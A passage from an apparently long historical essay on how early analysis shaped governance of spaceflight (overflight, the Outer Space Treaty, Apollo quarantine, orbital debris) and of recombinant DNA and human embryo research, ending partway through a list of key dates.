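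4. A scientific satellite would be awkward to oppose. Scientists from many countries were planning the International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the Earth in 1957 and 1958, and had already endorsed satellites as part of it. Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, noted in an annex that Soviet representatives belonged to the organisation.
5. Reconnaissance satellites could later claim the same freedom.

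A weakness of the plan was that the orbit described in its technical annex would not have tested the principle over the Soviet Union, the country most likely to object. A satellite launched from Florida into that orbit would have travelled no further north than 35 degrees, just short of the Soviet Union's southernmost point. It would have tested the principle over Mexico and India.

The Soviet Union solved this problem for the Americans. Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, travelled as far as 65 degrees north and south. It repeatedly crossed the United States, and no government protested. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, who had drafted the 1955 policy, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Soviet leaders had just flown a satellite over other countries, so they could not easily object when others did the same.

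Sputnik did not end the dispute over satellite overflight. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration against using satellites to gather intelligence. It dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had spy satellites of its own. Historians still disagree about how much overflight mattered in the 1955 decision, since scientists and the armed services had other reasons to want a satellite. But the legal analysis clearly reached officials before they acted. It helped them recognise within days that Sputnik had given them something they wanted, when they might otherwise have protested.

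### Officials had read about the shock

These officials had also read that the first launch would matter for prestige. The National Security Council paper warned that a Soviet first launch might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. Rockefeller called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Quarles that the Soviets would try to be first and could probably launch a satellite that year. According to Time's *Top Hand at Rand*, RAND had told the Air Force in June to expect a launch around 17 September, 17 days before the actual launch. Officials had also drafted a statement for the president of the National Academy of Sciences to read out.

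The United States could probably have put a satellite in orbit before the Soviet Union. In September 1956 the Army's rocket designer, Wernher von Braun, had a four-stage rocket on the pad in Florida that needed only a working top stage to reach orbit. His superior ordered him to make sure the top stage was a dummy. As Invention & Technology explains, von Braun's rocket came from a weapon and he had built missiles for Hitler, so it would have been a poor symbol of peaceful science. The government preferred the Navy's Vanguard, which drew on research rockets but needed an engine that did not yet exist. Under the 1955 policy, officials were supposed to win prestige and to establish a right of overflight without provoking anyone, and they gave up some prestige for the sake of overflight.

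Hall blames the surprise on this choice. Eisenhower and his advisers had played down the space programme for their own purposes, and so underestimated the shock that their documents had predicted. In 1956 they stopped officials from discussing spaceflight in public, which left Americans unprepared. Eisenhower also had secret evidence from U-2 spy planes that the Soviet threat was smaller than his critics thought, but he would not reveal it.

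The warnings were also vague about how much prestige was at stake. "Considerable prestige" is hard to compare with the cost of a missile programme. The estimated cost of the satellites, meanwhile, had risen from $20 million to $100 million by May 1957. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, dismissed the satellite as a "damn orange" in the air. The public also did not react exactly as predicted. Newsweek found "massive indifference" in Boston after the first Sputnik. Alarm grew after 3 November, when the Soviets orbited a half-ton satellite with a dog aboard, and again on 6 December, when Vanguard exploded on its launch pad. The 1955 paper had focused mainly on opinion abroad, but much of the political damage to Eisenhower was at home, as one might have expected from Lipp's older paper.

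### Microbes on the Moon

Biologists began to think about contamination within weeks of Sputnik. Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who won a Nobel prize in 1958, worried that a probe carrying microbes from Earth could spoil the search for life elsewhere, perhaps permanently, and that a returning spacecraft might bring back something dangerous. He took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, which in February 1958 urged scientists to plan lunar and planetary missions with great care. An international committee proposed a code of conduct the same year. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), formed in 1958 (Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues, 2010), took over the work and still does it.

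The first contamination rules came about a year before a Soviet probe, Luna 2, became the first human-made object to hit the Moon in September 1959. In 1964 COSPAR limited the chance that a planetary lander would carry even one living organism to less than one in 10,000. NASA heated parts of its early Ranger Moon probes to kill microbes but relaxed the practice after engineers suspected that the heat was causing failures. It baked both Viking landers before launching them in 1975 to Mars, where life seemed more likely. Scientists wanted clean landers for their own experiments, which made this advice easier to follow.

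In the early 1960s a group of scientists urged NASA to quarantine returning astronauts and samples to protect the Earth. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo programme, says that such cautions "had little effect on NASA's plans". The danger seemed remote, and nobody in the agency spoke for the life sciences.

NASA also commissioned a much broader study from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Donald Michael and his colleagues finished *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* in 1960. They considered how satellites might affect communications, weather forecasting and international relations, and briefly discussed how people might react to the discovery of intelligent life. The study mostly listed questions for others to research. It came almost nine years before the Moon landing, but it is hard to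 find a decision it changed.

### Banning bombs and claims

Lawyers had written about space since at least 1932, when the Czech lawyer Vladimír Mandl argued that a state's sovereignty should stop at the top of the atmosphere. In January 1946 the physicist Louis Ridenour, who later contributed to RAND's satellite report, published a short play in Fortune magazine in which several countries have thousands of atomic bombs circling the Earth. A general in the play explains that nobody can tell from a bomb's path which country sent it.

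The United States began by restraining its own military. Twelve days after Sputnik, Quarles told Air Force generals to stop planning to put nuclear weapons on satellites. LeMay and another general objected that the Soviets might arm their satellites anyway. Quarles kept to his decision because orbiting bombs would have undermined the case that American satellites were peaceful.

The UN General Assembly made the main rules in stages. In December 1961 it declared that international law applied in space, that all states could explore it freely and that none could claim any part of it. In October 1963 it called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and that December it adopted a fuller declaration of legal principles. The Outer Space Treaty, which made these rules binding, opened for signature on 27 January 1967. Its most important articles are these:

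- **Article I** lets every state explore and use space freely, and says they should do so for the benefit of all countries.
- **Article II** forbids "national appropriation" of space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or by occupation.
- **Article IV** bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies.
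- **Articles VI to VIII** make states responsible for what their companies do in space and liable for damage by objects they launch. Each state keeps control of the objects on its register.
- **Article IX** tells states to have due regard for one another's interests, to avoid harmful contamination, and to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference.

Formal negotiations took only about seven months in 1966, partly because the declarations had already supplied most of the text and partly because the rules required the superpowers to give up so little. Nobody could yet mine the Moon or keep soldiers there, and neither superpower knew which of them would arrive first, so a ban on claims protected each in case it lost the race. Orbiting bombs were also poor weapons. NSC 5520 had explained that a bomb released from a satellite would continue beside it in the same orbit. The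 bomb would need a rocket to bring it down, and it would pass over its target only at certain times. Intercontinental missiles were quicker and easier to control. The treaty did not mention reconnaissance satellites, which both countries valued by then.

The Soviet Union tested the limits of the weapons ban by developing a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. The American government chose not to call this a violation. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied the accusation but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. A large nuclear explosion in orbit could now do far more damage than Starfish Prime did in 1962. No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, though the drawbacks of doing so may explain this as much as the treaty does.

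Negotiators tried to go further with the 1979 Moon Agreement, which called the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and proposed an international system to govern mining once it became feasible. By then companies and governments could see that they might lose something by agreeing. Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and they do not include the United States, Russia or China.

### Apollo's quarantine

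Apollo 11 tested Article IX and the advice behind it two and a half years after the treaty opened for signature. Participants in a 1964 National Academy of Sciences conference on contamination had agreed that the danger from lunar microbes was real, and that a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail. They hoped, at best, to slow an organism's escape until scientists found a countermeasure.

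NASA began preparing to quarantine its Moon crews late, given that President John F. Kennedy had promised in 1961 to put a man on the Moon before the decade ended. According to a National Academies chronology, NASA looked for an existing building to use in November 1965 and found none adequate. Three months later a congressional subcommittee rejected its request for $9.1 million to build the Lunar Receiving Laboratory. NASA eventually got the laboratory and spent tens of millions of dollars on it.

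The historian Dagomar Degroot of Georgetown University examined the archives and published his findings in 2023. According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*, he found that the laboratory's glove boxes and sterilising equipment had cracked, leaked or flooded during inspections and tests. In the weeks after the astronauts returned, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to go into quarantine. The plans for a fire or medical emergency involved breaking the isolation.

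The spacecraft's design breached the quarantine before any failure at the laboratory could. The spacecraft vented cabin air during descent, and the crew opened the hatch in the Pacific. In 1965 a NASA official had written that the agency had a moral duty to prevent contamination even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule, but NASA kept the design. It also told the public that it could protect the planet, and largely hid the failures. Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

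NASA had good reason to think the risk was small, because the Moon has no air or liquid water. In 1969 it did not yet have the stronger evidence that came in the early 1980s, when scientists recognised that some meteorites had come from the Moon, so lunar rock had been falling to Earth for a very long time without any known harm. If the scientists of 1964 were right that people could not contain lunar microbes, the obvious remedy was to look for microbes before sending people, perhaps by using a robot to bring back a small sealed sample. A Soviet robot brought back lunar soil in September 1970, but waiting for such a mission would probably have made NASA miss its deadline.

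More time to think would have made little difference. Scientists had identified the problem more than a decade before Apollo 11 and correctly assessed the quarantine five years before the mission. In response, NASA built a laboratory and wrote procedures, but it did not change the spacecraft or the schedule. NASA kept the quarantine until 1971, after Apollo 14, according to another National Academies chronology.

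### A belt of debris

Debris from old spacecraft was easier to foresee than lunar microbes. In early 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers warned that orbital space might become a "celestial junkyard" within ten years. McDougall's *The Heavens and the Earth* mentions the warning among the legal questions that led them to favour a civilian space agency. The warning was only a phrase in a list, and no serious study of debris followed for two decades.

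The American scientific satellite Vanguard 1, launched that March, stopped transmitting in 1964 and will probably stay in orbit for centuries. Operators abandoned many other satellites and rocket stages in high orbits. In 1961 an American rocket stage exploded and scattered about 300 trackable pieces, more objects than all earlier launches had left in orbit.

In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, published *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*. They borrowed their method from studies of the asteroid belt, where collisions break large bodies into many small ones. They concluded that satellites would eventually collide, that the fragments would cause further collisions, and that a belt of debris could begin to form before the end of the century.

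A simple rate argument shows why. Suppose *N* large objects move at random through a band of orbits with volume *V*. Two objects collide if their paths come close enough, which we can represent by a target area *σ*, and they meet at a relative speed *v*. Each object sweeps out a volume *σv* every second, so its chance of a collision grows with *N*. There are *N* objects, and each collision involves two of them, so the total rate is:

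collisions per unit of time ≈ ½ × *N*² × *σv* / *V*

The band between 800 and 1,000 kilometres above Earth has a volume of about 130 billion cubic kilometres. With 2,000 large objects in the band, a target area of 10 square metres and a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second, the formula gives one collision about every 20 years. Doubling the number of objects to 4,000 quadruples the rate, to one collision about every five years.

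Whether collisions lead to a cascade depends on how long the fragments stay in orbit, and so on altitude. Suppose each collision produces 1,000 fragments big enough to destroy a satellite. A fragment is a smaller target than a satellite, so in this example it has roughly a one-in-85,000 chance each year of hitting one of the 2,000 large objects. If the fragments stay up for 100 years, they will cause about 1.2 further collisions on average. That is more than one, so debris will keep multiplying even if nobody launches anything else. At lower altitudes, the thin upper atmosphere drags fragments down much sooner. If they last only five years, they cause about 0.06 further collisions and the process dies out. These numbers are illustrative, and even a true cascade would take decades.

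NASA set up a small debris programme in 1979, and it had some early successes. Used stages of the American Delta rocket had been exploding because of leftover propellant. Engineers worked this out in 1981 and began to burn off the propellant, which cost little. Dead satellites were harder to deal with, because bringing a satellite down uses fuel that could otherwise keep it working longer. The main space agencies did not agree on guidelines until 2002. These were voluntary, and under them, operators were supposed to remove satellites from low orbits within 25 years of the end of their missions.

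By then some orbits may already have passed the threshold. In 2006 the NASA scientists J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson published *Risks in Space from Orbiting Debris*, which modelled what would happen if all launches had stopped at the end of 2004. They found that until about 2055 new collisions would create debris roughly as fast as it fell out of orbit, and that after that collisions would make the total grow. Such models depend on uncertain assumptions about how satellites break up, but several space agencies later got similar results.

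On 11 January 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its own weather satellites about 860 kilometres above Earth. The test produced more than 3,000 trackable fragments, the most from any single event. Chinese scientists had taken part in international work on debris for more than a decade, so China probably knew the risk. On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites, and it left about 2,000 more trackable fragments. Kessler and Cour-Palais had foreseen such an accident 31 years earlier.

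The Outer Space Treaty gives little help with debris. Article IX was written with biological contamination and interference in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers debris. Article VIII makes cleaning up harder, because a dead satellite still belongs to the country that registered it, and others may not remove it without permission. That rule made sense for protecting working satellites, but nobody seems to have intended it to let countries veto the removal of dead ones.

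### Constellations and mining

About 2,000 satellites were working in early 2019. By early 2026 there were roughly 14,000, and about two thirds belonged to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. Surveillance networks were tracking more than 40,000 objects in all, and the European Space Agency estimated that 1.2 million pieces of debris were larger than a centimetre, big enough to disable a satellite. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million more satellites, which would serve as data centres.

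Starlink satellites mostly fly at around 550 kilometres or lower, where a dead one comes down within about five years. SpaceX said in January 2026 that it would lower some 4,400 of them to about 480 kilometres that year, partly so that dead ones would come down sooner. In 2022 the American regulator cut its time limit for removing satellites from low orbits to five years, down from 25. Debris analysis has clearly influenced both decisions.

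So many satellites now depend on constant steering that losing it would be dangerous. Starlink satellites made about 145,000 manoeuvres to avoid possible collisions in the six months to May 2025. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), by Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, estimates that if satellites lost the ability to manoeuvre, a serious collision would be likely within days, compared with months in 2018. A severe solar storm could cause such a failure. The random-motion formula above does not describe satellites that avoid one another, so the safety of today's constellations depends on software and coordination that nobody in 1978 had reason to study.

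The treaty also left open whether a company may keep ice or metal that it digs up on the Moon, although Article II stops a country from claiming the Moon itself. The United States passed a law in 2015 that recognised its citizens' rights to such material, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The American-led Artemis Accords of 2020 say that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. About 60 countries had signed them by early 2026, but Russia and China had not. A UN working group is still trying to agree on principles. The diplomats of 1966 could have settled the question when nobody had money at stake, although insisting on an answer might have prevented agreement on the treaty.

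The harm done by leaving a question open depended on whether objects, investments or legal claims accumulated in the meantime. States have discussed since the 1950s where airspace ends and outer space begins, without agreeing on an altitude. This has caused little trouble, because few vehicles operate for long in the region between aircraft and satellites, and the problem has not grown. Debris, however, accumulates every year, and mining companies have acquired an interest in a particular answer on rights to space resources.

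### Analysis or interest?

Superpower interests explain much of the early success. The United States wanted to see into the Soviet Union, and each country wanted to avoid an expensive arms race in orbit and keep the other from owning the Moon. Governments did less when a rule would have required them to give up something valuable, as the Apollo schedule and the Chinese missile test show. Sputnik did more to establish freedom of space than any American memorandum, although Soviet leaders launched it for their own reasons.

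But officials could not have worked out what to do from interests alone. In 1957 the United States also had an obvious interest in condemning a Soviet object that flew over its cities. Its officials kept quiet partly because they had already worked out that they would gain more from a general right of overflight. Quarles followed the same reasoning when he refused, against the wishes of his own generals, to plan for orbiting bombs. Analysts had the most effect where they showed a government that it would benefit from restraint and give up little. The benefits of limiting debris were spread across every country and several decades, and few officials had a reason to make sacrifices for them.

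### The four dates

For overflight and the Outer Space Treaty:

- **First serious analysis:** October 1950, when Kecskemeti wrote his paper. RAND's 1946 study dealt mainly with engineering.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which became permanent in December 1959. RAND had studied satellites since 1946, but as one subject among many.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957, which set the precedent for overflight seven years after Kecskemeti's paper. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967, more than 16 years after the paper and two and a half years before the Moon landing.
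- **First large harm or crisis:** none since the treaty came into force that it was designed to prevent. Starfish Prime had damaged satellites in 1962.

For debris:

- **First serious analysis:** 1978, when Kessler and Cour-Palais published their paper. The 1958 warning about a junkyard did not work out the consequences.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** NASA's debris programme, in 1979.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the practice of abandoning spacecraft in high orbits, which began in 1958. The analysis therefore had a lag of 20 years, though it had a lead of more than 28 years over the Chinese test.
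- **First large harm or crisis:** the collision of February 2009, 31 years after the analysis.

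## Genetic engineering and embryo research, 1973 to 1990

Biologists began to worry about genetic engineering almost as soon as they had invented it. Within three years they had stopped some of their own experiments, met to write safety rules and seen the American government adopt a stricter version. They made most of the early decisions themselves, unlike the Chicago physicists of 1945, who could not reach the officials deciding about the bomb. The biologists considered the risk of accidental infections and perhaps an epidemic, but set aside the use of the same techniques in weapons, which the Soviet Union had already begun to pursue in secret. A few years later, an American board and a British committee each proposed a limit on research with human embryos, decades before any scientist could reach it.

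### The pause of 1974

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist uses one enzyme to cut DNA from two organisms, leaving matching "sticky" ends, and a second enzyme to join the pieces. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. A bacterium that takes up the altered plasmid can grow overnight into billions of cells, all carrying the foreign gene. Bacteria given the human insulin gene can make insulin.

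The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined *E. coli* DNA to DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. Berg consulted colleagues and gave up the experiment.

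In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method for combining DNA from any two organisms. The virologist David Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted it, and Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen it many years ahead. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to ask for a committee to study the hazards, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

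The academy's committee, with Berg as chairman, went further. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new plasmids that might make them resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, if they were not already;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

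They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research. The NIH set up the committee in October. Nobody could enforce the pause, but by Grace's account every laboratory observed it, including those whose scientists disagreed. The field was still small, and the letter asked for a delay of months.

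### Matching containment to risk

Around 140 researchers, with journalists and some company scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They had almost no data on how dangerous the experiments were. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out their decision to rank experiments by estimated risk and use stronger containment for the riskier ones.

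| Estimated risk | Main physical precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside, so that air flows inwards |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

The second kind of containment was biological. Scientists would use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive or spread outside the laboratory.

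Under the statement, a biologist who wanted to copy random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because nobody knew what the fragments contained and primate DNA was more likely than frog DNA to include hidden viruses able to infect people. Once the biologist had identified a fragment and shown it to be harmless, the work could move to a low-risk laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA could start in a low-risk laboratory, using the safest host available. The statement also listed experiments that nobody should yet do, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

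Combining the two barriers can greatly reduce the risk. If a laboratory lets a million bacteria escape each year and one in 100 million can survive outside, on average one survives each century. If one in 10,000 can survive, about 100 survive each year. These figures are illustrative, but the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace adds that moderate precautions do little against the worst dangers. If organisms escape about once a month, halving the chance of an outbreak would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay an outbreak that destroys civilisation by only about a month.

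On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened many participants by explaining that scientists and their institutions might be liable if the research hurt anyone. The organisers had not wanted a vote, because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. The few opponents included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, who had led the early warnings about contamination in spaceflight.

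### Three years to relax the rules

NIH (1976) issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded scientists, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection. Such experts could have told them how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, would cause an epidemic. A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together the evidence on this risk in June 1977.

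The revised rules did not take effect until January 1979. The Asilomar participants had expected frequent revision, but the NIH had included no procedure for it. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. Opponents also went to court, and in one lawsuit they tried to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the risk. The researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* to see whether the bacteria could infect mice. The court let the work proceed, and mice that were fed the bacteria did not become infected.

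After that the rules loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists two reductions in containment requirements in 1980. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. Some scientists wanted to make the remaining guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

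### Weapons and human genetics

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded two familiar subjects, biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings. People had argued about altering humans since the 1960s, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States, finds that much of the public saw recombinant DNA as a step towards doing so. Berg and Baltimore later told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They may well be right, since four days was hardly enough to settle even those questions. But the exclusions also meant that the best-known discussion of genetic engineering covered only the risk of accidents.

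Biological weapons already seemed to be under control. The United States had renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its drafters had thought ahead by banning the hostile use of microbes and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which covered genetic engineering before anyone had done it. But they provided no means of checking whether states complied.

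The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons under cover of civilian medical and industrial research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists who later left it said that its researchers had engineered strains of plague and anthrax to resist antibiotics, which is very close to the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked scientists worldwide to postpone. Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

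In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA in weapons and decided that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited this. The committee had read the treaty correctly, but the Soviet Union had been violating it for years. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

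A longer agenda at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a secret programme that Soviet leaders had already approved. It would have been more useful to act before 1972, when diplomats could still have insisted on inspections, though they might then have ended up with no treaty. Ken Alibek, another senior member of the programme, said that his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Frederick Dunn warned in 1946 that such suspicion could undermine a ban on atomic weapons.

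In the convention's defence, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the 50 years since the convention came into force. The convention may deserve some credit, but states may also have held back because biological weapons are hard to control and could infect their own people.

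### Cambridge and the companies

The scientists also said little at Asilomar about money. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich if the news had come out before the meeting.

The public entered the argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the plan in a local newspaper in June 1976 and called hearings. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's densest cities, and what would happen when waste went down the drain. The scientists at Asilomar had treated the hazard as a matter for laboratories, but the city council treated it as a matter of public health, over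 which cities had wide legal powers. Scheffler (2025) describes the dispute in *Asilomar Goes Underground*.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council wrote these safeguards into law and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. The board's members had no training in molecular biology, but they reached a moderate answer after a few months of study. David Baltimore still complained that Cambridge forbade work that the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere.

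Companies soon had more at stake than universities. In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge despite the city's unusually strict rules. Biogen reasoned in internal documents that the battle there "has been fought", whereas nearby towns without rules might still ban the work. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met fierce opposition in Somerville and Boston, which had no such rules, before settling in Cambridge in 1982.

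Scheffler argues that local regulation therefore helped the industry by making its prospects more predictable. The evidence is good, but both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the two influences are hard to separate. Vellucci himself changed his mind once the firms promised jobs and taxes. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products also ended interest in banning the research. This was the kind of entrenchment David Collingridge described, but the companies arrived after the first safety rules and mostly followed them.

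### Caution, overreaction or self-interest

The dangers considered at Asilomar turned out to be very small. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic microbes. Watson decided early that the precautions were unnecessary. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg said in 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to decide again.

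Imperiale and Casadevall agree that the fears were "greatly overstated" but still call the result a remarkable success, because scientists proceeded carefully and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Precautions can be sensible even if the danger never appears. Grace found scientists still divided over whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975. The pause itself delayed only a few types of experiment, for about seven months. The stronger complaint is that for two and a half years after June 1976, the NIH kept rules that it already had reason to change.

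Other critics object to who made the decisions. The Boston branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the Asilomar participants that the public had to take part. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who later served on the Cambridge review board, faulted the conference for considering mainly the experiments that participants wanted to do. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy more in its model of scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule.

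Grace's study supports part of this criticism. Many participants wanted above all to keep outsiders from regulating them, and scientists tended to think other people's experiments were riskier than their own. Grace could not tell whether the group would have halted a large part of its field if the evidence had looked worse. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can accept a short delay, but only weak evidence that they would give up something they badly wanted.

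It is also a poor example of long-range thinking. Baltimore recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because the experiments that were already possible gave them enough to do. They responded quickly to an immediate problem, and their early mistakes were on the side of caution and could be corrected.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, with a much broader agenda that included weapons, AI and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They produced 27 statements but no common set of rules. The 1975 method does not suit some of the technologies they discussed, because containment cannot be the main safeguard for an organism designed for release. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reports that researchers now envisage microbes that would live outdoors, for example in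 concrete, where they would repair cracks. Cobb notes that the participants again left out the genetic alteration of humans, although a scientist had already edited the genes of babies.

### The 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. The technique gave scientists human embryos to study. In May 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board of the US health department concluded that such research could be acceptable if nobody kept an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. By then an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting. The department never acted on the board's report, and the board ceased to exist in 1980.

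The British government appointed its own committee in 1982, under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Most of its 16 members were not scientists. Their 1984 report recommended the same limit, mainly for a different reason. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about 14 or 15 days and marks where the body will form. An embryo can split into identical twins until roughly that point, so it is hard to regard as a single individual before then. The committee wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety", and did not claim that biology had settled the moral question. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

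In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but opponents kept it from passing by using up the time available for it. Scientists and patients then campaigned for research into infertility and inherited disease, while a voluntary authority licensed laboratories under the committee's limit. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made it a crime to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, or after 14 days at the latest. More than a dozen other countries adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines.

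For decades scientists could rarely keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In May 2016 teams in Cambridge, England, and New York reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments because of the 14-day limit.

Pressure to change the 14-day limit began immediately. The third and fourth weeks of development are hard to study without growing embryos for longer, and they matter for understanding miscarriage and some birth defects. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden work and suggested that regulators consider them case by case, if the public supported this. In November 2024 Britain's regulator recommended a limit of 28 days, which would require a new law.

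The limit held until 2016 partly because nobody could break it. The same was true of the ban on claiming the Moon, which states accepted while none of them could use the land. Those years are therefore weak evidence of whether scientists would obey a rule that made them give something up. The 2016 experiments are better evidence, because both teams had living embryos and a scientific reason to continue.

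The rule was also easy to follow and to enforce. Inspectors could check it by counting days, and British scientists who broke it could lose the licence they needed. In return, the limit protected research in the first two weeks from a Parliament that had come close to banning it. Warnock's committee didn't have to predict how fast the science would advance or which experiments would prove useful. The Asilomar rankings went out of date as evidence came in, because they depended on estimates of danger. The 14-day limit rested on a moral compromise, so better laboratory techniques could increase the amount of research it prevented but could not prove it wrong.

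Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and its drafters did not foresee other ways of making one. In 2001 a court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made by cloning. Parliament hurriedly banned reproductive cloning, and higher courts later overturned the ruling. Since 2023 scientists have used stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to build structures that closely resemble a 14-day embryo. The Act's 14-day limit on embryo research does not apply to them.

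### The four dates

For genetic engineering:

- **First serious analysis:** July 1974, when Berg and his colleagues published their letter. The 1973 letter only asked for a study.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, in October 1974.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the decision at Asilomar in February 1975 to resume most experiments, seven months after the letter. Scientists could have stopped again, but could not have recalled an organism that escaped and spread. For weapons, the decision was the Soviet expansion that began in 1973, about a year before the letter.
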